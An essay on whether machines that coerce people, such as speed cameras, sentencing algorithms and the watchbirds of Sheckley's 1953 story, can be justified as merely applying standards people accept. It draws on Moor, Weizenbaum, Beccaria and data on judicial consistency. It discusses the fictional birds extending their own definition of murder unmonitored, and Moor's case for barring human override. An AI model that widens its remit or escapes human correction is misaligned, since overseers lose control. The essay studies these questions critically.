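# Can a machine that coerces people be justified as merely reinforcing human judgement?

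## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Automated decision-making is the use of machines or software to make decisions about people. Cameras linked to computers issue speeding fines, screening programs reject job applicants, and platforms close accounts without any employee looking at the case. Defenders of such systems commonly say that the machine only applies standards people already accept. A science-fiction story from 1953 contains both this defence and the worry it is meant to answer.

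In Robert Sheckley's story *Watchbird* (1953), published in Galaxy Science Fiction, flying machines patrol every American town. Each detects the brain waves and gland secretions that most murderers in the story give off just before they act, and knocks the would-be killer down with an electric shock. If shocks fail, its instructions allow it to kill. Seven manufacturers meet a government representative to hear that production can start, and one of them, Charlie Gelsen, objects. He is entirely in favour of a machine that stops murder, but he is troubled by the learning circuits, which let a watchbird work out new definitions of murder on its own. Without these circuits, the birds would stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. He fears letting a machine make "decisions that are rightfully Man's". Another company president tells him that the watchbird will "only reinforce the decisions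 made by honest men from the beginning of ...".

That answer is meant to justify the machine without any appeal to results. If the bird only carries out what honest people decided long ago, nothing further needs defending. The government man agrees, but he adds a different argument, that no other method can stop a murderer before he strikes and that holding back on philosophical grounds would be unfair to the innocent people who die each year. Because that argument depends on lives saved, it would apply equally well to a machine that enforced something nobody had ever decided.

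Gelsen's phrase "Rightfully Man's" is a claim about who may decide, and he gives no reason for it. Later, when the watchbirds have stretched "murder" to cover surgery and ploughing, he can point to a disaster, but he still wonders whether he knew what he meant. The disaster is evidence against that machine, but the story leaves open whether a watchbird that made no such mistakes would still be wrong to use.

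Both questions concern whether a machine should have power over people at all. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on automated decision systems, separates this question of legitimacy from fairness, which concerns how someone uses power they already have. On this view, legitimacy comes first, because anyone who argues only about how evenly a power is applied to different people has already assumed that the power is legitimate.

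### Coercion, standards and their application

A coercive decision imposes force, detention, a penalty or a serious loss on a person whether or not that person agrees. A parking fine is an example, because the car's owner owes the money whatever she thinks of it. Philosophers disagree about how broadly to define coercion. Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, writers from Aquinas to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen mostly understood it as the ability to carry out a decision against resistance, which let Kelsen count detention and the confiscation of property as coercion. In 1969 Robert Nozick tied the concept to threats. Roughly, one person coerces another by credibly threatening them with bad consequences if they do something, so that they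 refrain partly because of the threat.

On Nozick's account, the first watchbird shock is force rather than coercion, because the thief it hits has had no warning. Coercion begins only when people have learned what the birds punish and stay at home. The wider sense of coercion, which includes force without warning, is more useful here because a machine that strikes without warning needs justifying at least as much as one that threatens. Counting dismissal from a job as coercive uses the word more broadly than Kelsen did, but there is a precedent in John Stuart Mill, who thought that preventing people from earning a living could control them as effectively as prison.

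A standard is a general norm before anyone has applied it to a case, such as "do not kill" or "do not exceed 50 km/h". Application is the step from a standard and the facts of a case to a verdict about one person. Suppose a car is recorded passing a school at 63 km/h. Before concluding that the driver owes a fine, someone or something has to settle whether the reading is right, who was driving, and whether it matters that the car was an ambulance. The company president's answer skips this step. Honest men may well have decided, since the beginning of time, that murder is wrong, but none of them decided that Dinelli, the panicking thief whom a watchbird knocks down in a grocer's shop, was about to commit murder.

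Discretion is an official's permission to choose whether and how to apply a standard. A traffic officer uses it when she stops a man for speeding as he rushes his wife to the maternity ward, and lets him go with a warning. Delegation means giving another person or a machine the power to reach verdicts on one's behalf, as a head teacher does when she lets class teachers hand out detentions. Delegation does not always include discretion. If the head teacher also lists exactly which offences earn a detention, she keeps the discretion and the class teachers only apply her list.

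Tax offices depend on both discretion and delegation. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a power to cancel the interest on late tax in some circumstances where doing so would be "fair and reasonable". The statute gives this discretion to the Commissioner of Taxation. Too many people ask for relief for one official to consider them all, so the Commissioner delegates the power to deputies, who authorise more junior officers to use it in their name.

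### Whether computers decide

Gelsen's worry assumes that a machine can make decisions. The philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that it can. His argument depends on two distinctions.

In the narrow sense, to decide is just to arrive at a selection. Someone who picks a card in a card trick has decided in this sense, whatever went on beforehand. In the broad sense, deciding also includes investigating and evaluating the possible courses of action before selecting one. A sceptic can grant that computers decide in the narrow sense, much as a tossed coin does, but deny that they ever decide in the broad sense.

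Moor's counterexample is A. L. Samuel's checkers program. No computer could search every line of play, since Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10^40 choices, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a polynomial whose terms stood for features of the board. Over many games, some of them against itself, it changed the weights on those features and tried out new ones. It started as a poor player and eventually beat a human champion. Moor regards this as a paradigm of decision-making, in which the program analyses a situation, finds the available moves, evaluates them and selects one. A person could use the same polynomial, only more slowly, and nobody would deny that the person was deciding.

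He also says that decisions can be unconscious. Drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else, and people choose their clothes without knowing why.

A different objection is that computers never decide anything because only the people who use them do. Here Moor brings in his second distinction, between the ability to decide and the power to decide. Power comes from being in the right position with the right authority. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election. Voters use the president to make decisions, and the president makes them all the same. People can delegate power to a computer in just this way, so the fact that they are using it does not show that it isn't deciding. Moor thought the wording had practical consequences. To delegate decision-making power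 is to delegate control, and people who insist that the computer is only their instrument are likely to underestimate how much control they have given away. (He was no enemy of doing so, and would have barred computers only from setting our basic goals and values.)

Legislators have nonetheless written something like the users-only view into law. Under section 101B of Australia's *National Health Act 1953*, when a computer program takes administrative action, the law treats the official responsible for the arrangement as having taken it. The legal magazine LSJ describes a similar clause that the Australian parliament added to the Migration Act in 2001, which treats the minister as having made whatever decision the program made. Such clauses are useful because they settle who has to answer for the result. But they are weak evidence that only users decide, since parliament would hardly need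 to treat the minister as having made the decision if the minister had actually made it.

The judges in *Pintarich* split over a related point. A taxpayer owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43, and all three judges thought it naturally meant that this sum would clear the whole debt. The taxpayer borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then said it had never decided to cancel any interest. Two of the three judges agreed, because a decision of this kind requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had the authority to cancel all of it but believed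 that amounts over $75,000 had to go to someone more senior, so he held Moor's power to decide without knowing it.

Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the mental-process test might soon be "an artefact of the past", as several government departments already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk. The case is limited evidence on whether a decision requires a mental process, since a person did press the keys and the majority was ruling on one tax provision. Still, anyone who took the majority's test as a general definition would have to say that a fully automatic fine is not a decision, because nobody reached a conclusion in their head, even though the driver would still owe the money. Moor's usage is better for asking what justifies coercion. In that usage, a machine decides a case when its output settles what happens to the person and nobody else reaches a verdict, whether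 or not the machine has a mind.

Gelsen seems to have wanted to draw the line at something like Moor's broad sense. Unlike a bird with fixed sensors, which responds to a signal, a bird with learning circuits works out what to look for. But Gelsen was quite willing to build the fixed bird, which would also have knocked people down without any human deciding, case by case, that they deserved it.

### Three ways to automate a decision

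How much a machine contributes to a verdict depends a good deal on where its rule came from. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their book *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan distinguish three ways such a rule can arise.

The simplest case is a coded rule. People set the standard and programmers turn it into explicit instructions, without machine learning. Examples are a speed camera that compares a measured speed with a limit, and the software that government agencies use to check whether someone qualifies for benefits. Moor's example shows how little the computer may add. A company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when it has only found the fifth of the workforce with the least seniority. People chose both the number and the criterion. Programmers can still change a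 policy by accident, or because it was too vague to code as it stood, but people can at least check the program against a written policy.

Often no written policy exists. Moderators on a social network may agree that a post is abusive without being able to say what makes it so. The company can then train a model on their past rulings to give the ruling they would have given. This is a case of learned judgement. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of an essay-marking model that learns from the grades teachers gave earlier essays. It may come close to the teachers' grades by a method no teacher would defend, such as rewarding sophisticated vocabulary.

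In outcome prediction, decision makers choose an event they care about, a model finds which recorded facts about people have tended to go with that event, and the decision makers use its forecast for a new person to decide what to do. The model copies neither a written rule nor anyone's past verdicts. For example, the risk tool COMPAS forecasts whether a defendant will reoffend, and a court may rely on the score when deciding whether to grant bail or hold the defendant until trial. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this method "predictive optimization" in *Against Predictive Optimization*, and they regard any use of it as illegitimate until the developer shows how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

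The method also changes what people argue about. A college with traditional admissions debates how much achievement, character and special circumstances should count. If it switches to prediction, it debates which outcome to forecast, such as the grades applicants would earn if admitted, and past data largely determine how much each factor counts.

Outcome prediction can be hard to separate from learned judgement. A model meant to forecast crime usually forecasts arrests, because the records contain arrests, and police officers choose whom to arrest. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think many supposedly objective predictions reproduce human judgement.

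On this scheme a watchbird is an odd mixture. Engineers coded a definition of murder, scientists who had studied murderers found bodily signs that predict a murder, and the learning circuits extend the definition from there. The company president's phrase about reinforcing "the decisions made by honest men" sounds most like learned judgement, which is the one element missing because nobody in Sheckley's story trains a watchbird on how honest people ruled in particular cases.

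### Where a human can stand

None of the three routes determines what people do once the system is running. A court can treat a risk score as one factor among several, or officials can tie the same score to an automatic rule.

A person may decide every case, using a machine's output as advice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who looks at a computer's credit assessment and then decides whether to lend. It contrasts this partly automatic decision with a spam filter, which works without human involvement.

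People may also decide only some cases. Australia's immigration department told The Koala News that its computer-assisted processing includes decisions to grant student visas, but that a human officer makes every decision to refuse one (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*). A person therefore makes the decisions that harm applicants. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a Canadian directive for federal institutions that instead requires a human to make the final decision whenever a system is in the two highest impact levels. Justice Kerr described bulk systems in which people become involved only after the decision, when someone seeks a review of the result.

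Finally, people may just set the rule and let the machine apply it. The watchbirds work like this. They return to the factory once a week for a repair check, and in between, as Gelsen complains to his engineer, "No one is monitoring them."

A job title doesn't reliably show which of these arrangements is in force. People tend to trust a computer's recommendation, a habit known as automation bias, and they may also follow it to reduce their own responsibility. If they lack the time, background or skill to judge the individual case, they end up rubber-stamping the recommendation. A clerk with half a minute for each file formally decides every case, but the machine's recommendations determine nearly all of the outcomes.

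## The argument that the machine only applies standards people already accept

The company president in Sheckley's story defends the watchbird in one sentence, and the sentence is more plausible than some of the things it depends on. Spelled out in full, it becomes the argument from accepted standards, which holds that a machine's coercion needs no further justification because the machine only applies standards people already accept. The steps are these:

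1. People accept a standard, and they accept that officials may answer breaches of it with force or a penalty.
2. The machine coerces people only where the standard calls for it.
3. Applying a standard to a case adds no moral decision to the one people made when they adopted it.
4. So the machine may coerce anyone whom an official could coerce under the same standard.

A speed camera outside a school supports the argument well. Most drivers accept both the limit and the fine for breaking it. Nobody seems to have made any further judgement about right and wrong in applying them.

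The argument depends mainly on the claim that applying a standard adds nothing to it. If applying a standard does involve a moral decision, then people who accepted the standard have not yet accepted that decision, and someone has to justify letting a machine make it. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that the machine has the right to enforce its verdicts. Reaching the right verdict is not enough to give anyone that right. A neighbour with an accurate radar gun can establish that a driver was speeding, but she can't fine him. Defenders of the machine usually assume that a public authority has lent it that right.

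### What "only applies" can mean

The phrase covers at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Taken literally, the argument means that the machine follows the same rule as the officials. Showing this requires comparing the program with both the written rule and what officials do in practice, in awkward cases as well as ordinary ones. If tax staff have always let people off when a payment arrives a day late after a bank holiday, a program that charges everyone the penalty follows the written rule but not the one the staff were using. General wording also leaves some cases open, which makes it harder to say what the same rule would be.

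A defender may claim instead that the machine gives the verdicts people would give, however it arrives at them. The natural test is to give the same cases to the machine and to people, and count how often they agree. That count means little without knowing how often people agree with each other. If two experienced officials agree in 75 per cent of cases, a machine that agrees with each of them in 75 per cent is as close to them as they are to each other. The defender must also say whose verdicts the machine should match, since officials, voters and the people being coerced may all give different verdicts.

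People would take back some of their verdicts. An official who found out that she refused more applicants just before lunch probably wouldn't want a machine to copy her. Defenders of the machine therefore have reason to claim only that it gives verdicts people would endorse on reflection. Evidence for that claim is harder to get, because researchers would have to give people the facts, the opposing arguments and some time, and then ask whether they stood by the verdict. They would also have to settle in advance how much reflection is enough, or a defender could dismiss every objector for not having thought hard enough.

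The final claim is that the machine is a mere instrument. Gelsen's chief engineer, Macintyre, tells him that watchbirds are no more dangerous than a car, a calculator or a thermometer, and have no more consciousness or volition. He may be right about consciousness, but a thermometer at home is harmless because a parent who sees a reading of 38.5 degrees still decides whether the child stays at home. If a school connects the same thermometer to a gate that locks out every child above 38 degrees, the device decides, in Moor's sense, who comes in, even though it still has no mind. The evidence therefore has to concern how the device is used, specifically whether people can check the reading in some other way and who decides what happens next. Where a fixed rule settles what happens, as at the school gate, calling the machine an instrument adds nothing to the claim that it follows the same rule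 an official would.

### Judges as mouthpieces and machines

Long before computers, writers described human judges as merely applying the law. Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that a nation's judges are only "the mouth that pronounces the words of the law", passive and unable to soften its force or rigour. Later lawyers took him to mean that judging is mechanical. Schönfeld (2008), in *Rex, Lex et Judex*, traces that reading to the debates over the French Civil Code about fifty years later. Maillia-Garat, speaking for a legislative assembly, quoted the phrase to show that judges must keep to the letter of the text. Portalis, speaking for the drafters, protested that this misrepresented Montesquieu, but Maillia-Garat's reading prevailed.

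Schönfeld doubts it because Montesquieu was writing about England, where judges made much of the law, and because Montesquieu sided with the French high courts, which wanted a voice in government. A draft passage that Schönfeld quotes gives another reason for doubt. In it, the English judge shows the jurors the text of the law, and they decide whether what the witnesses describe falls under it. If Montesquieu had this arrangement in mind, the judge could be a mere mouth because the jury applied the law.

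The idea of a mechanical judge is much clearer in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) by the Milanese reformer Beccaria. He denied that criminal judges have any right to interpret the law. He wanted them to reason by syllogism, starting from the general law, asking whether the act conforms to it, and concluding with liberty or punishment. Once judges consult the spirit of the law, he thought, a man's fate depends on the judge's digestion, passions and connections with the accused, and the same court punishes the same crime differently at different times. Beccaria knew that following the letter of the law could also give bad results, but he thought these would be temporary because they would force the legislature to correct the text. In the meantime, he argued, people could work out exactly what punishment a crime would bring.

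If a program replaces the judge, this is a serious argument for coded rules. It does not support the learning circuits, which do what Beccaria forbade judges to do. He would also have rejected the company president's appeal to honest men "from the beginning of time". He wrote that an ancient agreement cannot bind people who did not exist when others made it, and that laws get their authority from the allegiance of living subjects. On that view, only acceptance by the people who now live under the watchbirds counts.

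In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber described an image of the judge as a vending machine. People put in the case file and the fee, and they get back a verdict and the reasons for it, both read mechanically from a legal code. Weber was not recommending this, and he noted that many people angrily rejected the image, perhaps because a thoroughly bureaucratic legal system comes fairly close to it. He thought bureaucracy offered speed, precision and official business done without love or hatred. He didn't think written rules settle every case, but he thought officials with room to choose still had to act on reasons that others could debate.

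### How consistently people apply the same standard

Macintyre also defends the watchbirds by saying, "You can't bribe them or drug them." The defence of the machine is most persuasive as a comparison with human officials, because officials often apply the same standard differently.

US asylum cases are a good test, since a single judge decides each one and the stakes are high. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) estimates how often two judges at the same court would decide the same case alike. Nobody can observe this directly, because the second judge never hears the case. The estimate therefore depends on how similarly judges respond to things the records leave out, above all the merits of the individual claim. If their responses are independent once the recorded facts are fixed, two judges would agree in about 73 per cent of cases. Allowing for some shared response,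 which the paper describes as more than reasonable, raises the figure to 78.2 per cent, and a much larger allowance raises it to 85.9 per cent.

The paper illustrates the middle figure with eight judges, seven of whom would decide a case one way and one the other. Two judges picked at random would agree with probability 7/8 × 6/7, or 0.75. At 78.2 per cent agreement, handing the case to a different judge would change the result more than one time in five. Assuming independence, agreement is only about 60 per cent in New York City, against 73 per cent overall.

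Even these figures may overstate how consistently judges apply the law. Judges who refuse most applicants will often agree with each other, even if they choose whom to accept at random. The research organisation TRAC reports in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) that the grant rate fell from 38.2 per cent in August 2024 to 19.2 per cent a year later. Two judges granting asylum at random at those rates would agree in 53 per cent of cases in the first month and 69 per cent in the second, even though they had become no better at applying the law.

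Raw grant rates are weaker evidence, although they look more dramatic. According to Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*, one New York judge granted asylum 96.5 per cent of the time between 2020 and November 2025, and another 3.9 per cent. Some of that gap could come from differences in the cases, such as one judge seeing more people without lawyers. But differences in access to lawyers can't explain all such gaps, because two judges before whom nearly everyone had a lawyer granted relief in 91.6 and 29 per cent of cases. As TRAC points out, random assignment within a court should give judges with enough cases roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, so large differences in grant rates point to the judge. This holds only if assignment is as random as the courts claim.

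Individual judges also decide similar cases differently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared decisions in similar cases, some made by the same judge and some by different judges. Most judges agreed with their own decisions between 60 and 80 per cent of the time, and with other judges only slightly more often than chance. Some of the mismatches may have had good reasons, since similar cases are not identical.

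Panels avoid that problem because several judges decide the same case. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study of panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States that tested the common assumption that a judge who is stricter in general will be stricter in every case. The assumption failed in up to half of the cases where judges disagreed, and sometimes the judge with the most lenient reputation wanted the tougher sentence.

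Chen's *AI and Rule of Law* lists football, the weather, the judge's lunchtime and the preceding case among the things that should not affect a verdict. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate how likely white and Black defendants were, on average, to commit misconduct before trial. They found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups came from the unequal effect of the judges' decisions. A fixed program gives the same output for the same input at any time of day, but it can still have bias built into it, which it will then apply to everyone.

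This evidence supports using the machine but weakens the argument that it only applies accepted standards. If applying a standard added nothing to it, two honest and alert judges with the same law and the same file should reach the same verdict. Beccaria would reply that they disagree because of bad digestion. That is convincing for some differences, since everyone agrees that digestion should not affect a verdict. It is less convincing for the panels, where judges hear the same case and still disagree. A general tendency to be strict or lenient often fails to predict these disagreements, which suggests that the judges give different weight to different features of the case. Even if one of two judges has simply made a mistake, a programmer who wants the machine to decide correctly must first work out which one.

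The inconsistency of officials therefore supports the claim that a machine replacing them might apply a standard at least as well as they do. Someone can accept this and still think that the machine's verdicts need their own justification.

### Chiao's sentencing algorithm

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues for automation without assuming that applying a standard is mechanical. Criminal sentences are supposed to be proportionate to the offence, but the law often leaves each judge to decide what is proportionate, which risks arbitrariness and bias. In *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), he considers an algorithm that would predict what sentence a judge in the jurisdiction would consider proportionate in a particular case. This is learned judgement in the sense used earlier.

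One attraction is that people don't have to agree on what punishment is for. A court can predict that judges would give a burglar two years without deciding whether the point is to deter others or to give him what he deserves. Chiao also argues that the algorithm is consistent with moral particularism, the view that no general rule captures how much a feature of an act matters, because the same feature may count against one act and in favour of another. For instance, a victim's trust in the offender might make a fraud worse and a careless accident easier to forgive. A coded rule would need a fixed weight for trust, whereas a prediction can vary with the rest of the case. He argues that such an algorithm wouldn't necessarily undermine justice in individual cases either. Another defence, *Sentencing by Computer* (2018), adds that computers would be faster than judges, might be more transparent,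 and could remove discrimination from sentencing if people design the programs carefully.

People would still do part of the work of applying the standards. Someone would have to tell the algorithm whether the offender had shown remorse or acted under pressure, and findings like these are a large part of sentencing.

On the retributivist view, sentencing disparity is unfair because offenders fail to get what they deserve. Ryberg, in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, questions whether reducing disparity with an algorithm would remove that unfairness. Suppose three judges would give the same burglar two, four and six years, and he deserves two. An algorithm that gives every such burglar four years removes the disparity, but now none of them gets the right sentence, and the average error is still two years.

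Chiao has since argued that sentencing algorithms should be compared with courts as they are, because no court has ever met the ideal. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter written partly in reply, grants that an incremental improvement can be worth having. But it objects that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing what ideal it is meant to approach. In the case of the burglars, the algorithm is an improvement if the ideal is equal treatment, but not if the ideal is giving offenders what they deserve.

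Chiao accepts that applying standards adds a moral decision, which judges make every time they pass sentence, and proposes to forecast that decision. Anyone who defends the machine this way has to explain why a forecast of a judge's decision should have the same authority as the decision itself.

### The murders that a fixed watchbird misses

The premise that the machine coerces only where the standard requires it concerns whom the machine coerces, while the 70 per cent estimate for watchbirds without learning circuits is the share of murders they would stop. Suppose that in one town ten people set out to commit murder in a year, and a fixed watchbird stops seven of them and touches nobody else. It has missed three murderers, but every shock it gave was justified under the standard. A learning bird that stops all ten, along with a butcher and a surgeon, prevents more murders but applies the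 standard less faithfully, because it also coerces two people who were not attempting murder.

For even the fixed bird to apply only standards people already accept, they must accept more than a ban on murder. A policeman in the story says that "they can't hang you for murder until you commit one". The bird strikes before any crime has happened, so people must also accept force against someone who is about to kill. Most people probably do when the threat is as plain as a gun pointed at a grocer.

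The other 30 per cent is harder. Some murderers don't give off the usual bodily signs, and Macintyre says that to stop them the watchbird must "search out new definitions of murder". He is treating two tasks as one. The first is to find new evidence that a person is about to commit murder, which doesn't change the standard. For example, a watchbird detects a hired gunman called Greco even though he feels nothing as he takes aim and gives off none of the usual signs, and what he is about to do is murder by anyone's definition. The second task is to count more kinds of act as murder, as the birds do when they start attacking slaughterhouse workers.

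A bird could stick to the first task only if it had a reliable way, apart from bodily signs, of checking who is a murderer. It has only the engineers' definition, on which murder is an act of violence that breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of a living organism. That definition covers the killing of cattle from the start. It also covers lawful executions, and one watchbird knocks down a prison warden as he reaches for the switch of the electric chair. "This isn't murder, you idiot!" a guard shouts, and legally he is right. The breadth of the definition did little harm while the birds relied on bodily signs, but it mattered once they had to use the definition to find the remaining murderers.

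Macintyre later admits that the engineers should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen answers that they would first have to know what murder is and why, and that if they knew this they wouldn't need watchbirds. His second claim is wrong, since people who know what murder is can still commit it. But his first is a real difficulty for the company president. To qualify the conditions, someone has to make moral decisions about executions, self-defence, war and animals, and general agreement that murder is wrong doesn't settle them. In the story the birds settle these questions for themselves and then enforce their answers. Montesquieu, in a passage that the Modern History Sourcebook reprints, feared governments in which the same people make the laws, carry them out and judge.

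A more effective machine is not necessarily less faithful to people's earlier decisions. Engineers could have given the birds a fixed, narrower definition of murder and let them learn only new ways of detecting murderers. Any innocent people the birds then struck would be victims of ordinary error, like a driver fined because of a faulty camera. But the watchbirds that Gelsen's industry built do not "only reinforce" earlier decisions, because of the same circuits that were supposed to catch the last 30 per cent of murderers.

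### The people the machine would save

The government representative also argues that restricting the watchbird would be unfair to the people it could save. This argument does not depend on people already accepting the standards the watchbird applies, and it deserves more respect than the company president's reply. Someone a watchbird could have saved has a real complaint against people who withheld it because machines made them uneasy. Telling her that the bird might have had to interpret the word "murder" would not answer that complaint.

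This does not answer Gelsen, though, because the representative argues as though the only choice were between the learning bird and no bird at all. Gelsen objects only to the learning circuits, and on the official estimate a bird without them would still stop 70 per cent of murders. His proposal would therefore leave only the victims of the other 30 per cent unprotected. That could still be a great many people, and the representative could fairly ask Gelsen what he would say to them.

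An argument from lives saved can also count against the machine. The watchbirds at first cut violent crime in half, and then in half again. Later, when they are guarding cars and attacking spiders, a police captain reports that homicide has risen by 50 per cent. The concern for innocent people that supported using the birds is then a reason to get rid of them.

Anyone who defends the machine by pointing to the lives it saves also has to count the people it harms. In one scene an old man tries to swat a fly, and a watchbird gives him a mild shock that stops his weak heart. He was as innocent as anyone the representative had in mind. If fairness to innocent people is the reason for using the machine, its defender has to explain why the people it saves have a stronger claim than the people it kills by mistake, and saving more people than it kills is only part of that explanation.

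## What a moral objection to delegation would have to show

In Sheckley's story, Gelsen never explains why some decisions belong to people. Joseph Weizenbaum tried to explain it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Weizenbaum was an MIT computer scientist famous for ELIZA, a chatbot whose users alarmed him by believing it was intelligent. Buchanan's review (1976) describes the book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Those tasks included judging and psychotherapy.

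### Weizenbaum's objection and McCarthy's reply

Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might sometimes reach correct verdicts, though "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", in a passage that Berry (2024) quotes at length in *Judging Computation*. Even if a computer acquitted an innocent man, Weizenbaum would object to the basis for the verdict.

Weizenbaum (1976) argues in *A Response to John McCarthy* that people and computers learn about the world through different experiences, so a computer's intelligence must always be alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs. He sets no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, so on his view a computer could be cleverer than any judge and still be unfit to judge. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, as summarised by the Social Science Research Council, distinguishes deciding, which is computation,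 from choosing, which takes judgement. A person who is choosing can weigh a burglar's remorse against his victim's distress without first giving each a number.

John McCarthy, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford, attacked the book in a review. He observed that if nobody should do a task, computers shouldn't do it either, and Weizenbaum conceded this. Both men thought psychotherapy was sometimes worth doing, but they disagreed about whether a machine should do it. McCarthy saw no objection if the machine cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but does harm as well. He feared that a computer's patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that the practice would spread an image of human beings that would seriously harm the whole culture.

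McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. That wording lets him treat the harm Weizenbaum feared as a side effect, which doctors can test for. Researchers could ask patients after six months of computer therapy whether they had begun to see themselves as objects. If they hadn't, that part of the objection would fail. A clinical trial would be much worse at detecting a change in what a whole culture thinks a human being is.

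McCarthy also denied that a difference in experience prevents understanding. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind can develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. His example shows that people can understand the world even when they lack a great deal of ordinary experience, but this is less than he needed to show. A deaf-blind child still has a human body, gets hungry and usually grows up in a family, none of which is true of a computer.

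Ten years later, McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, still set no limit on what a program might learn about people. He wrote that it might come to know more about us than we do, just as we know more about dogs than dogs know about themselves, though he called his optimism "just an opinion". The comparison with dogs partly helps Weizenbaum, because a vet can know everything about a dog's kidneys without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Weizenbaum similarly complained that many surgeons come to see people as things to cut and sew. But he still needed to show that a computer could only ever have that kind of knowledge of people.

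### Competence under clear and fuzzy standards

Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. An outsider who knows little about a community may well judge its affairs badly, but a visiting doctor may know more medicine than anyone who lives there. Similarly, a computer that never has a bacterial infection may be very good at making decisions about infections.

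Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by the "bases" of a decision. If the word refers to a computer's internal workings, a difference from human judges proves little. People trust one another's decisions without seeing inside one another's heads, and Moor thought that a computer that decided better than people would very likely use a different method. If the word refers to the reasons a computer could give, people can check whether those reasons are good.

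The reasons behind a decision matter more when it is hard to tell whether the decision is correct. Moor calls standards clear when every decision is plainly correct or incorrect, and fuzzy when at least some decisions are hard to classify. A gambler who keeps picking winning horses doesn't need to explain his choices, because anyone can check whether a horse won. Grading standards are fuzzy, so nobody can count how many correct grades a professor has given, but a colleague can ask why she gave a particular essay a B.

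Moor thought computers could already give reasons of this kind. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It had over 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action, and it could show a doctor why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases, although experts sometimes disagree about the right treatment. Moor then imagined a computer that supported its court rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. He admitted that this might never happen, but if it could, Weizenbaum was wrong to say "always and necessarily".

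Moor's reply answers the claim that computers are bound to be incompetent judges, but it is weaker as a case for putting one in a courtroom. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice, so a doctor who checked the explanation was also checking the advice. Another computer might write a good legal opinion that had nothing to do with how it reached its verdict. Moor also allowed that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to make some decisions, which is a separate matter from competence. The neighbour with the accurate radar gun is competent to say who was speeding, but that doesn't confer the authority to fine them.

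### Moor's three maxims and his one prohibition

Moor then considered three rules for limiting what computers decide. He called them "dubious maxims" because each is plausible but has a counter-example.

One objection is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that chose which shoe they put on first in the morning would be a pointless intrusion. But people might also want to make medical decisions that a computer could make far better. Moor thought that saving lives and reducing suffering could then matter more than the freedom and pleasure of deciding.

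Another maxim is that computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. His counter-examples are certain kinds of factory work and long space journeys, which can be so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than to make people do the work.

The maxim he found most reasonable is that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. He challenged it with an imagined case in which human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, computers drive far more safely, and the accident rate rises sharply whenever people override them. In that case, it would be better to stop people from overriding the computers.

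None of these counter-examples involves punishing anyone. The patient gets better treatment by giving up a choice about her own care, and the driver gets a safer journey by giving up control of the car. But the verdict was never the defendant's to make, and the computer's competence may bring him only a more accurate conviction. Moor's examples show that the maxims fail as rules for all decisions, but they leave open whether a narrower rule about coercive decisions would survive.

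Moor himself thought people should treat computer decision-making as a means, and use it wherever it serves their goals and values better than the alternatives. His one exception was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which take priority. By basic values he meant things like promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. Because people judge everything else by these values, they would have nothing further to appeal to if a computer changed them, for instance by putting the welfare of computers above that of humans. He didn't think this prohibition would restrict computers much, because people rarely change their basic values.

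Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that computers cannot be kept from choosing values, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined in computer decision-making. For example, a bail program that decides who waits for trial in jail has to treat some level of risk as too high. Setting that level lower jails more people who would have done no harm, while setting it higher releases more people who will hurt someone. Wherever the level is set, the program's decisions give liberty some priority relative to safety.

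Moor could answer that people choose the level of risk and the program only applies it. This is a good answer when officials have debated a single number. It is less convincing when a program has learned to trade off dozens of considerations, because perhaps nobody chose the resulting priorities. Moor's prohibition must either cover these priorities, which would restrict computers far more than he expected, or miss many of the value judgements that matter most to the defendant.

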